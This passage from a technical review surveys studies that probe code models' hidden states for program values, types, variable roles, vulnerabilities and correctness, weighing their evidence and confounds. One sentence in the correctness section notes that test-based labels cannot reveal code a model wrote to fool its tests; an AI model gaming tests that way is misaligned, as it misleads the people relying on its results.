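*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond chains of assignments, which take no arithmetic to follow. It tested existing models on 24,300 short Python programs with loops, conditions, function calls and sums, each with a single-digit answer. Most of its detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model with 7 billion parameters.

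At each layer, they trained a linear probe to test whether the answer could be read from the hidden state of the last token. They also tested whether the model could use that information without going back to the code. They copied the hidden state into a second run, where the prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

On average, a probe could decode the answer 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Because the probe picks among ten digits at every layer, it will sometimes be right early by luck, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required correct readings at two or three layers in a row.

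The gap can be especially large in programs with nested function calls. The model reached a usable correct answer and kept it in 61.1% of programs with calls one level deep, but in only 2.5% of those with calls three levels deep. The layer where a linear probe first found the answer hardly changed, so the model was failing to use information that the probe could read. Longer sums went wrong at a later stage. When the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, success fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, and in 47.5% of the four-step programs the model had a usable correct answer at some layer and then lost it. Across all program types, putting the earlier hidden state back in at a later layer rescued about half of the cases where the model had lost a correct answer.

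This supports the use of probes, because a probe can recover the right answer from a model's hidden states even when the model's own answer is wrong. It also suggests that a model of this size can do little in a single pass. These programs are far simpler than `save_name` and its callers would be in a real project.

Chen and colleagues also compared loops with the same computation written out line by line. The written-out versions led to more wrong answers, although the probe found the answer at about the same layer in both. For 107 matched pairs in which each step changed two variables, they traced the difference to the MLPs in two late layers. Copying the outputs of those MLPs from the loop run into the written-out run closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's score but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Writing out a loop might therefore affect a probe on an earlier layer less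 than it affects the model's own answer.

Results on real code are much less encouraging. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran the official solutions to two sets of Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, and recorded the final values of variables. They tested whether probes could recover those values from four code models. In three of the four, the probes did about three times as well as guessing among all possible values. But the right value often appears in the prompt, and a random pick from the values there would be right about 31% of the time. The probes did 0.9 to 1.2 times as well as that, which is no detectable improvement.

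Probes gave a similar result on a puzzle about the contents of boxes. They mostly recovered information given in the text rather than the results of later steps, identifying the stated initial contents 54–87% of the time but the contents after the changes at most 29% of the time.

Ravulapalli and Chadha got a positive result with Python programs in which the right value never appears in the text. When any of six models gave a wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would. However, the right value was often the model's second choice, and the probe never beat the model's own scores for the possible answers.

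A probe can outperform a model's stated verdict without revealing anything beyond the model's output scores. Suppose a model scores "safe" and "flawed" and answers with whichever scores higher. "Safe" always gets 0, while "flawed" gets −1 for flawed code and −2 for safe code, so the model always answers "safe". A probe on its hidden states could catch every flaw that the verdict misses, but so could a threshold of −1.5 on the score for "flawed". To show that the hidden states contain extra information, a probe has to outperform a classifier trained on the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran that comparison on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had to recall which task a prompt had assigned to which name. On the questions the fully trained model got wrong, the hidden states had no detectable advantage.

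### Types, data flow and the jobs of variables

Static analyzers mostly compute facts that hold over many runs, such as a variable's type or which statements can affect it. In `save_name`, the `memcpy` call has a control dependence on the check, because the check decides whether the call runs. It also has a data dependence on the parameter `len`, because the number of bytes to copy comes from `len`.

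*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked for such relations in seven older models, including CodeBERT, StarCoder and CodeLlama. A probe received the hidden states for two pieces of code and predicted whether one depended on the other. Probes recovered the code's grammar well, but did worse on dependences and worst on control flow, the order in which statements can run. StarCoder and CodeLlama did not do much better than models a small fraction of their size.

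As far as the later studies show, nobody has published results from exactly these probes on current models, so the change since then is hard to measure. Later experiments do find more in the hidden states, at least for facts that are apparent from the code. *How Language Models Understand Nullability*, by the code-model research group dmodel, examines whether models recognize that a variable might hold no value, a common cause of crashes. Models learned to handle such variables within a small stretch of code before they learned to follow them across a program. Larger models and those trained for longer represented this property more clearly.

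Types show the same decline from local facts to inferred ones. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, generated matching Java and Python programs and trained linear probes on two small code models, SantaCoder and CodeLlama. They scored each probe by its accuracy minus that of the same kind of probe trained on random labels. On Python without type annotations, the results were:

| Task | CodeLlama | SantaCoder | Best possible |
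|---|---|---|---|
| Type of a function's argument | 84 | 85 | 87.5 |
| Type of the result | 44 | 40 | 87.5 |
| Which of two functions fits | 12 | 4 | 50 |

The argument's type is often obvious from a nearby line such as `n = 30328`. To get the result's type, the model has to identify which function accepts that argument and what the function returns, and the scores fall by half. A probe trained on this unannotated Python also worked on Java, scoring 73 for SantaCoder and 47 for CodeLlama, so it did not rely only on Python's syntax.

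Variable names still have a strong effect. When Gorgone and Carcassi gave variables misleading names, such as one suggesting that a number was a string, the argument score fell from 84 to 61 for CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 for SantaCoder. These errors may come as much from how a model uses its information as from what information it has. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) reports that five models mispredicted types in altered programs, but that adding a suitable vector to the hidden states restored correct predictions.

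The largest test on real code concerns the jobs that variables do. The computer scientist Jorma Sajaniemi sorted these into eleven roles, originally to help explain programs to beginners. A "most-wanted holder", for example, keeps the best value found so far:

```python
for x in arr:
    if x < best:
        best = x
```

Without the `if` line, `best` would hold the latest value, which is a different role. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) labelled the roles of 1.7 million variables in 126,926 source files and trained linear probes on five open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on matched pairs of variables with and without a role. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered their score by less than two points.

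They then edited code to remove a variable's role. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81–88% of 1,698 pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the text of the code. But with the threshold fixed in advance, the probes still classified 68–71% of the edited versions as having the role. The vulnerability direction that Melo and colleagues found had the same weakness.

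The probe's accuracy also depended on where it read the hidden states. It ranked only 50–59% of the pairs correctly at the variable's own name, but 79–92% at the end of the statement, because by then the model had processed the whole operation.

Evidence that the models use these directions is weak. Vasson and colleagues removed individual sparse autoencoder features associated with the roles and had the models write code. In the largest model, the role disappeared from 131 of 187 programs, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. This result was not clearly better than the result of removing random features.

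Vasson and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both took their labels from Joern, a program-analysis tool, so a probe that matched those labels perfectly would only reproduce what Joern had already computed. Such experiments can show that a model has learned some of what analyzers compute, but not that it has learned anything they miss.

### Models trained on program runs

Some newer models learn from recorded runs of programs as well as from source code. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), Meta's CWM was the first open-weights model trained this way at large scale, and it reliably predicts what Python programs do line by line. CWM writes out the program's state as it predicts each line, so each line gets its own passes through the layers and the result can be read without a probe. A probe's advantage would be speed, since writing out a long run takes many tokens.

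*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains why even an excellent simulator has trouble with real code. A branch may depend on a random number or a reply from another computer. A loop may be so long that the model skips to an estimate of its result. Or the task may be to work back from an output to an input when several inputs would fit. In all these cases, the model can't compute a single next state and has to spread probability over several.

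Results for types, variable roles and step-by-step simulation are therefore better with newer models, but nobody has shown that a probe can reliably recover computed values from ordinary code. Most of these experiments used open models with a few billion parameters, so the results may well understate what the hidden states of the strongest current models contain.

### An estimate next to an interval

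Jin and Rinard describe the information their probes recover as an abstract interpretation, because the robot's position, direction and view ahead are a simplified description of the full grid. Unlike a sound analyzer, however, the model can miss rare cases, because next-token training encourages it to get common cases right but doesn't ensure that it covers every case.

The difference shows up in a short example, where an earlier check ensures that `n` is between 0 and 126:

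```c
char buf[64];
int half = n / 2;             /* rounds down */
int rest = n - half;
buf[rest] = '\0';
```

The largest possible value of `rest` is 63, so the write is safe. Interval analysis gives [0, 63] for `half` and then [0 − 63, 126 − 0], or [−63, 126], for `rest`. It raises a false alarm because it does not track how `half` depends on `n`. If a model had learned the rough rule that subtracting half of a number leaves about half, a probe on that model would put `rest` at 63 or less and correctly classify the write as safe.

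If the earlier check lets `n` go up to 127 instead, the largest input makes `half` round down to 63 and `rest` equal 64, one byte past the end. The interval for `rest` becomes [−63, 127], and the alarm is now correct. But the probe misses the overflow, because the rough rule still holds for 127 of the 128 possible inputs and its estimate hardly changes.

The probe in this example is hypothetical, and a polyhedral analysis that recorded how `half` depends on `n` could get both versions right. But the two kinds of error are typical. Interval analysis includes states that can't occur, while a learned estimate can miss rare states that do, and off-by-one errors tend to occur in those rare states. If interval analysis raises no alarm about a write, a probe can't add anything about whether it stays in bounds. A probe could help sort the alarms, but using it to delete them would remove both the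 false alarm at 126 and the real one at 127.

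## Probes that look for vulnerabilities in existing code

Several 2026 studies had open models read existing functions with real vulnerabilities, along with the repaired versions, and compared the hidden states. In nearly every model, the hidden states contained a signal of the vulnerability, usually a stronger one than the model's own answer. This signal is much better at identifying the flawed function in a pair than at classifying a single function as vulnerable or safe. Some of it probably reflects how programmers write patches rather than what makes code unsafe.

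### Flaw types that were not in the training data

A probe trained and tested on the same types of flaw may learn only what code of those types looks like. Functions with SQL injection flaws, for example, all build database queries. Wiryadi points out that LPASS, an earlier system that applied linear probes to compressed language models, was trained and tested on the same types of C and C++ flaw.

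Wiryadi trained and tested on different types of flaw. The training data were Python functions from SVEN, a collection of vulnerable functions and their repairs, and covered four types: path traversal (a file name that leads outside the intended folder), command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. In all four, text from an attacker is interpreted as part of a file path, command, web page or database query. The test data came from PatchEval, whose patches contain little except the repair. After excluding every flaw labeled with any of the four training types, 234 Python flaws remained. Developers had fixed 147 of these by changing a single function, and those 147 give the cleanest comparison.

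The table shows paired accuracy on those 147. The last two columns use the same model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether each function was vulnerable, either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

| Model | Probe | "Yes" probability, at once | "Yes" probability, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 49.0% | 55.5% |
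| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 33.6% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 56.2% |

All five probes did statistically significantly better than guessing, though the lowest 95% confidence interval starts at 52.7%. The probes were all trained and tested on the same functions, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

The two Qwen probes scored 76% and 80% on another 169 PatchEval flaws whose types overlapped those in the training set, about ten points higher than on all 234 flaws of unfamiliar types. For the other three models, the difference was three points or less, so most of what their probes learned was not specific to the four types in the training set.

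The result may not extend beyond Python. In preliminary runs, probes scored at chance on flaw types found mainly in C and C++. Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the sample size or the type of flaw was responsible.

### What the model's own answers contain

When Wiryadi's models wrote out a verdict, they gave the same one for both versions of a function in 72–97% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt, and got both versions right in only 1–13%. The probabilities the models assign to the verdicts do differ between versions, so they can be used to rank almost every pair. The probe's lead over these probabilities is less secure than its lead over the written verdicts. It was ahead for every model and prompt, but when the model reasoned first, the lead was significant only for DeepSeek-Coder 33B.

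The scores for DeepSeek-Coder also show how this comparison can mislead. When the model answered at once, its probability of "yes" was higher for the vulnerable version in only 33.6% of pairs, far below 50%. Reversing the score would have ranked about 66% of the pairs correctly, more than the probe's 61%. Labelled examples are needed to discover that the score should be reversed, but the probe needed them too. The model's figure rests on fewer pairs because it often gave no usable verdict. The patches may have caused the reversal, if the security checks they add make a model more likely to answer "yes" to a question about vulnerabilities.

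A larger experiment leaves less room for this objection. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* compares four methods on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, using the same six open models for each:

| Method | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written verdict, with ties counted as half | 50–57% |
| Probability of "yes" | 45–55% |
| Activation oracle | 43–52% |
| Linear probe | 81–82% |

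An activation oracle is an add-on network that answers questions in words about a model's hidden states. Here, reversing the oracle's "yes" probability would never raise its score above about 55%. The researchers also cut each function off just past the patched lines and asked the oracle whether the code ended with a bounds check or a null check. Its answers barely differed between the repaired and flawed versions, although the linear probe could separate most of the same pairs.

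Unlike the other methods, the probe was trained on labelled pairs of the same kind as the test pairs, which gave it an advantage. A classifier trained on the model's output scores would have been a fairer comparison.

### Why pairs are easier than single functions

Melo and colleagues found the widest gap between the two kinds of score. A single direction ranked 87–88% of pairs correctly, but its AUROC on single functions was at most 0.648. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, scoring 0.635–0.644. The paired result held on two more collections of C code, including SVEN, where the direction ranked 86–87% of pairs correctly. Wiryadi's poor early results with C and C++ may therefore have more to do with the method or the unfamiliar flaw types than with the language.

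The two scores are compatible because functions differ from one another far more than a function differs from its own repaired version. Suppose the scores of safe functions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a flaw adds an amount drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.505, regardless of the function's own score.

In a pair, the function's own score is on both sides and cancels out. The flawed version ranks higher whenever the added amount is positive. Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. Then

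paired accuracy = Φ(0.57 / 0.505) = Φ(1.13) ≈ 0.87

Between two unrelated functions, nothing cancels. The difference between a random flawed function and a random safe one still averages 0.57, but its variance is now 1 for the first function, 1 for the second and 0.505² = 0.255 for the flaw, or 2.255 in total. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 1.50, so

AUROC = Φ(0.57 / 1.50) = Φ(0.38) ≈ 0.65

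These inputs were chosen to fit the published figures, and Melo and colleagues used a different classifier for each figure. The calculation shows only that one signal could produce both figures.

One possible remedy for the variance between functions is to estimate what each function would score if it were safe and subtract that from its actual score, much as the paired comparison does. Melo and colleagues suggest using a calibrated set of comparison functions to make the estimate. If such a set removed three quarters of the variance between functions, the AUROC in the example would rise to about 0.74.

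The figure of 0.648 may also be somewhat too low. Before training the single-function classifier, Melo and colleagues compressed each hidden state to 50 numbers, which kept 61% of the variance. The discarded variance could easily contain a difference as small as that between `>` and `>=`. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* reports that probes did better without this kind of compression. But keeping 100 numbers instead of 50 changed the AUROC by less than 0.01.

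Wiryadi's probes, which used no such compression, reached an AUROC of 0.77–0.85 on single Python functions. The test had only 152 functions and covered only the four vulnerability types used in training. Injection flaws may also be easier to detect without the surrounding code, because they often appear in a single expression, such as a query built by concatenating strings.

Probes distinguished types of flaw much better than they distinguished flawed code from safe code. When Melo and colleagues trained probes to tell one type from another using only vulnerable functions, the median AUROC was 0.877. This is probably weak evidence that probes can detect flaws, since code that queries a database looks different from code that copies memory whether or not either is safe. For similar types of memory error, which occur in similar code, the AUROC was only 0.58–0.72. Training the same probes on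 the repaired versions of the functions would be a simple check. If they separated the types just as well, they would be detecting the code's purpose rather than its flaws.

### Length and added checks

Patches usually add code, often a check. A probe could therefore rank pairs correctly by responding to the addition, without reflecting whether the code is safe. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* tests this explanation most thoroughly, with probes on 67 open models and variants of them. They ranked 76–83% of the pairs correctly, but the rule that the shorter version is the vulnerable one beat them all. Restricting the test to certain pairs gives a clearer picture:

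| Pairs | Probes | Word-frequency classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 76–83% | 73% |
| Lengths within 5% of each other (564) | 72–83%, median 78% | 64% |
| Lengths 5–20% apart (319) | 80–89% | 85% |
| Lengths further apart (117) | about 85% | about 85% |
| Vulnerable version longer (125) | 41–64%, median 55% | 45% |

The last row overlaps the three above it. On pairs of nearly equal length, the typical probe beats the word-frequency classifier by 14 points, so it uses something besides length and vocabulary. But the probes do little better than chance when a patch removed code, so what they detect depends on code that patches add.

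An added check often makes code safe, so a probe that responds mainly to the presence of a check is not necessarily using a false cue. But it would have trouble with checks that are present but wrong. The repair to `save_name` changes one comparison and adds no statement, so such a probe would give both versions nearly the same score. Researchers could test for this by inserting an irrelevant check into a flawed function and seeing whether the score improves, but none of these studies reports doing so.

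Another missing control is a probe on a network with random weights. The 67 probes had similar scores even though the models' verdicts varied a lot in quality. Perhaps every model learns the same thing about vulnerabilities, or perhaps the signal comes from such superficial features of the text that almost any network would preserve it.

Melo and colleagues partly controlled for length. In their main collection, the vulnerable functions are 20% longer on average, so a bias towards shorter code would not help there. For the single-function classifier, they removed the part of each hidden state that length predicts, and the peak AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.66. For the direction that ranks pairs, they describe a similar adjustment but give no figures. That description is puzzling because they fitted the effect of length separately to the vulnerable and the safe functions. This normally leaves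 each group with an average of zero, and the direction is the difference between the two averages, so it would also be zero.

They acknowledge that the direction may reflect code changes in general. Testing this would require before-and-after pairs from ordinary edits, such as simplifications, but they found hardly any such collections for C. Two of their results strengthen this concern. A direction learned from buffer overflows also correctly ranked 84% of information-disclosure pairs and 80% of resource-leak pairs, although these flaws have little in common beyond having been patched. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal reached full strength by layer 3 of 28, which seems early for a model to have connected a check with a write several lines below.

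Wiryadi reports no comparison with length or word frequencies. Four of the five probes used the maximum of each number over all the tokens in a function. Extra code can raise a maximum but will rarely lower it, so these probes could easily be sensitive to added code.

This matters for code review, the use Melo and colleagues have in mind. Each test pair contains a flawed version and a repaired one, but most changes a reviewer sees neither create nor remove a flaw. If the probe responds to additions in general, it will treat a routine new check as a security improvement and a harmless simplification as a risk.

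### Sparse autoencoder features for Java bugs

A probe built on sparse autoencoder features could be easier to interpret, because one can look up what each feature responds to. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, tried such probes on ordinary Java bugs with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They selected the features that changed most between buggy and repaired functions and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees.

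The best F1 scores were 0.89 on a collection of 90 recent bugs, 0.76 on 488 bugs from the Defects4J collection and 0.67 on 162 bugs that researchers had inserted into short exercises. Buggy and repaired functions were equally common, so flagging every function as buggy would also score 0.67. The 0.89 comes from about 36 test functions. The researchers split the functions at random and do not mention keeping the two versions of a function together, so the training set may have included a nearly identical version of a test function.

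It was also unclear whether the features represented bugs. One was active where a function joined the parts of a web address, and the bug there was an unwanted slash. But the feature may mark only a place where bugs are common. The researchers warn that sparse autoencoders find seemingly meaningful features even in networks with random weights, so their features may reflect surface patterns in the code.

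### One forward pass with context

Most earlier probes examine a function without its surrounding code. Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, also describe the data in two previous studies as toy datasets. One is Khatri's work on the prefill, the stage in which a model processes its input before writing anything. The other is *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, in which linear probes did far better than asking the model directly. When asked directly, one Qwen code model in that study correctly classified only 25% of vulnerable examples and 55% of secure ones.

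REVA is meant to screen each new function as a coding agent writes it. It works in four steps:

1. It builds a prompt from the function and its context. The context includes a description of what attackers can control in the project, which agents prepare in advance, along with warnings from the analyzer Semgrep, the places that call the function, and related definitions from the same file. The median prompt has 3,840 tokens, of which 601 are the function.
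2. An open model processes the prompt in a single pass and writes nothing.
3. REVA collects the hidden states of the function's own tokens at four layers.
4. An attention probe gives each token a weight, combines the hidden states accordingly and produces a risk score.

The probe has 570,000 parameters. Lbath and Amini trained it on 3,789 pairs of flawed and repaired functions from PrimeVul, both to classify each function correctly and to rank each flawed function above its repaired version. Because the probe is more powerful than a linear one, its accuracy is weaker evidence about what the model has already computed. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average lowered validation accuracy by 4.2 points.

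The test set has 435 pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table compares REVA with two agent systems, all running on the open model GLM-5.3-Flash. VulTriage looks up descriptions of flaw types and puts the function's control and data flow into words. VulAgent uses several agents to propose flaws and check them against the project's code.

| | REVA | VulTriage | VulAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 59.2% | 52.8% |
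| Safe functions flagged | 40.0% | 46.0% | 19.8% |
| Pairs with both versions right | 22.3% | 26.0% | 14.3% |
| Pairs reversed | 2.3% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Seconds per function | 1.3 | 362 | 3,495 |
| Cost per 1,000 functions | $1.30 | $13.30 | $97.80 |

REVA's lead over VulTriage on this model is within the margin of error, but REVA was far faster and cheaper. On two other open models, REVA was 5 to 7 points more accurate than either agent system. Lbath and Amini counted a function as safe whenever an agent system reached its token limit before giving a verdict. They could not reproduce VulTriage's published accuracy of 63.6% with GPT-4o. Neither comparison includes the frontier agents that can trigger most of CyberGym's flaws.

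When the same models answered yes or no to the same prompts, their accuracy was 7.4 to 8.7 points below the probe's, close to guessing. Larger models do somewhat better. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reports verdicts on 200 PrimeVul pairs from models that had no context and no training on PrimeVul. On balanced pairs, accuracy equals 50% plus half the difference between the percentage of pairs judged correctly and the percentage reversed, which gives 57% for Grok 4.3 and 52.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

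The context in the prompt seems to have contributed little, since giving the model only the function lowered accuracy on the validation set by 1.9 points, which was not significant. This is surprising because Risse and colleagues could not establish any of their confirmed flaws from the function alone. A missing check, for example, can make a flaw more likely than not without proving that one exists, but the probe may also have learned to recognize patched code. Lbath and Amini argue against this because REVA often labels the two versions in a pair differently and seldom gets them backwards. That rules out features that both versions share, but not traces of the patch. Length alone is unlikely to explain the result, because functions vary in length far more than a patch changes any one of them. Lbath and Amini do not report results for a word-frequency classifier on the same split, which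 would be a useful check.

REVA's accuracy fell from 66.2% in cross-validation on the training set to 60.0% on the test set, so it lost more than a third of its margin over guessing. Keeping each project entirely in the training or the evaluation data lowered cross-validation accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. Lbath and Amini think the rest of the drop probably comes from the age of the code, because PrimeVul's test functions are its newest. A detector in use always works on code newer than its training data, so 60.0% is the better estimate of its accuracy in use.

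### Screening 10,000 functions

In real projects, flawed functions are much rarer than in a test set made of pairs. Suppose 1 function in 100 is flawed and REVA performs as it did on the test set, flagging 60% of flawed functions and 40% of safe ones. For 10,000 functions, the results would be:

| | Flawed | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 3,960 |
| Cleared | 40 | 5,940 |

A developer who read all 4,020 flagged functions would find 60 flaws, compared with about 40 in the same number of functions picked at random. Only 1.5% of the flagged functions would be flawed. The rest would be false alarms, a far higher share than developers accept from an analyzer.

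This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the safe functions in the test were all repaired versions of flawed ones. Ordinary code, such as a function that adds up a list of prices, should be easier to recognize as safe, but nobody has measured REVA's false alarms on such code.

A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss most of the flaws that the current one catches. If the scores of flawed and safe functions follow bell curves of equal width, REVA's results imply that their centres are about half a standard deviation apart. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, almost the same as Melo and colleagues found with different models, data and probes. A threshold that flagged 1% of safe functions would then catch about 3 of the 100 flaws and raise 99 false alarms.

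Using REVA to choose which functions an agent examines could still save money. Running VulTriage on all 10,000 functions would cost $133 at the prices in the test. Screening them with REVA would cost $13, and running VulTriage on the 4,020 flagged functions would cost another $53. The total of $66 is about half as much, but 40 of the 100 flaws would never reach VulTriage. The savings grow with the price of the agent. Lbath and Amini plan to test whether this combination finds more flaws than an agent alone for the same budget.

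### Comparisons with analyzers

None of these studies shows a probe correctly classifying programs on which a strong analyzer fails. Neither Wiryadi nor Melo and colleagues ran an analyzer on their test functions. Lbath and Amini ran Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder, which were 50.8–51.3% accurate on the PrimeVul pairs.

REVA classified about 522 of the 870 functions correctly, and the best of the three analyzers about 446. Even without a function-by-function comparison, this means REVA was right about at least 76 or so functions that the analyzer got wrong. But the three analyzers are lightweight tools, and CodeQL or ESBMC might have caught the same flaws if given code that compiles.

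CASTLE's small programs would allow a direct test of a probe, which could show that it is useful by finding some of the 97 flaws, out of 150, that ESBMC missed. The probe would have to train on other code and improve on ESBMC's results by more than CodeQL does.

Researchers could test a probe where an analyzer provably fails by generating programs around a known blind spot. For example, if `buf` has 64 elements and `y` is 63 − `x`, then `buf[x + y]` is safe because the index is always 63, but interval analysis flags it anyway. If `y` is 64 − `x` instead, the index is always 64 and the alarm is correct. A generator could produce thousands of such programs, half safe and half unsafe, with different names, constants and distances between the lines. Interval analysis would flag them all, so a probe that could separate them at all would improve on it. The safe and unsafe versions would also have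 the same length and the same number of checks, which removes the cues that make the results on patches hard to interpret.

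## Probes that predict whether code is correct

A secure function can still fail its specification. For most code, the closest thing to a specification is a few sentences of English, which an ordinary analyzer cannot use. A language model can process those sentences together with the code, so several groups have trained probes to predict whether a program matches its task description. The probes do quite well on average, mainly because they identify the tasks that a model tends to fail. They are much worse at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones for the same task.

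### "Correct" means passing the tests

These studies count a program as correct if it passes the tests that come with its task. There are not many of them. The HumanEval benchmark has about eight per task, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call on software libraries, has about six. Passing them is a weaker condition than meeting the specification on every input. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list:

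```python
def largest(values):
    best = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

The function gives the right answer for [3, 1, 2], [5] and [0, 9, 4], so it would pass a test suite of those three lists. But for [−3, −1] it returns 0, which is not in the list. With those tests, the function would enter the training data labeled as correct, and a probe would learn to give such code a high score. The studies therefore cannot show whether probes catch mistakes that the tests miss, including mistakes in code that a model wrote to fool the tests.

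### A direction for correctness

Other wrong programs do fail their tests but look fine to a reader. Here is one that Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, use as an example, with shorter names. The task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from 0:

```python
def odd_total(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):   # should start at 0
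        if lst[i] % 2 != 0:
            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

For the input [5, 8, 7, 1], the correct output is 5 + 7 = 12, but the program checks positions 1 and 3 and returns 1. The code model CodeLlama 7B gave this program a higher probability than a correct one.

Ribeiro and Devanbu looked for a direction in a code model's hidden states that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. For each training task, they paired the benchmark's reference solution with a failed attempt by another language model. They ran the code model on each program together with the task, recorded the hidden state at the last token, and subtracted one program's hidden state from the other's. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. A new program's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction, at the layer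 that worked best on a separate set of tasks.

Researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model had to pick the one correct program out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness direction | 50–56% | 41–61% |
| Stated confidence, on a seven-point scale | 25–38% | 7–41% |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the code is correct | 24–41% | 7–27% |
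| Probability of the code itself | 5–6% | 21–37% |

The direction did best for every model, but it could have done so by recognizing where the code came from. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models had written all the wrong ones. The bottom row shows that this difference is easy to detect, at least on BigCodeBench. Reference solutions had the highest probability of the four programs only 5% of the time there, compared with the roughly 25% expected if they looked like any other code.

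A second experiment removed this cue. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the direction was used to pick the best one. On BigCodeBench, picking with the direction fitted to that benchmark gave a correct program slightly less often than picking at random, for all four models. Directions fitted to other data did a little better. The differences amount to a handful of tasks, because Ribeiro and Devanbu had kept only very hard tasks that three larger models failed. On HumanEval, the fitted direction beat random choice for two models, matched it for one and was 13 percentage points worse for the fourth. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Coder, from 64.5% to 85.1%, but that model also reached 85.1% with a single attempt per task when its sampling was less random.

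### Programs that differ only in the mistake

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tests 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, training data, benchmark and model. The only choice that was generally better on both benchmarks was subtracting the average hidden state of the wrong programs from that of the right ones, instead of using PCA. The best place to read the hidden states depended on the benchmark. In one set-up, averaging over all the code's tokens gave 71–77% on BigCodeBench and reading only the last token gave 48–54%, but on HumanEval the last token did better. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) describes a method that learns which hidden states to read for each model.

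The study also tested whether cleaner training data would produce a better direction. A correct program and an independently written wrong one differ in many ways besides the mistake, so the study used mutants, which are copies of the reference solution with one small change, such as `==` turned into `!=` or a statement deleted. Changing `>=` to `>` in `save_name` would be one such change. The study kept only mutants that failed the tests. A language model also rewrote the mutants, for instance by renaming variables, and the study kept each rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original mutant.

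Directions fitted to mutants were good at recognizing other mutants. They ranked the correct program above its mutant in 83.3% of new pairs from BigCodeBench and 71.6% from HumanEval. Adding the rewrites changed these figures by less than two points, so the wording of the code seems to matter little here. But the same directions did badly at picking one correct program out of four:

| Pairs used to fit the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
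|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and failed attempts, same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Reference solutions and failed attempts, another benchmark (MBPP+) | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Right and wrong solutions that one language model wrote | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Reference solutions and mutants, same benchmark | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| The same, plus rewritten mutants | 19.0% | 48.5% |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy (a mutant) is a different skill from judging an independent attempt. About 13 points of the shortfall on BigCodeBench came from choosing the wrong layer, but the direction still did much worse there at its best layer. The mutants may also be too easy to spot. Some contain code that few programmers would write, such as `if True:`, and a direction that responds to odd code would detect those even if it carried no information about the task.

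The BigCodeBench column also fits the suspicion that the probe may be detecting what kind of author wrote the code, not whether it is correct. Accuracy is above chance only when the right and wrong programs in the training pairs have different kinds of author. The rewritten mutants are evidence against this explanation. A language model had reworded them, and they still did not help, though light rewording may leave much of the original style in place. The explanation fits the HumanEval results poorly, because mutants worked nearly as well as failed attempts. Some of the HumanEval signal is therefore probably about correctness. The failed attempts on HumanEval came from models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters, whose mistakes may be easier to recognize.

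### Probing the model that wrote the code

The hidden states of the model that wrote the code might contain more information about its mistakes, because they come from the process that produced those mistakes. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, built a system called OPENIA on this idea. OPENIA feeds the last layer's hidden state at the final generated token to a small neural network, which predicts whether the code will pass its tests. Five open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, wrote ten solutions to each task.

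On new tasks from familiar benchmarks, OPENIA was right 73–79% of the time, compared with 64–75% for two classifiers that received only the finished code. The comparison favored OPENIA because judging whether code is correct requires knowing its task, and the hidden states OPENIA reads reflect the task description as well as the code.

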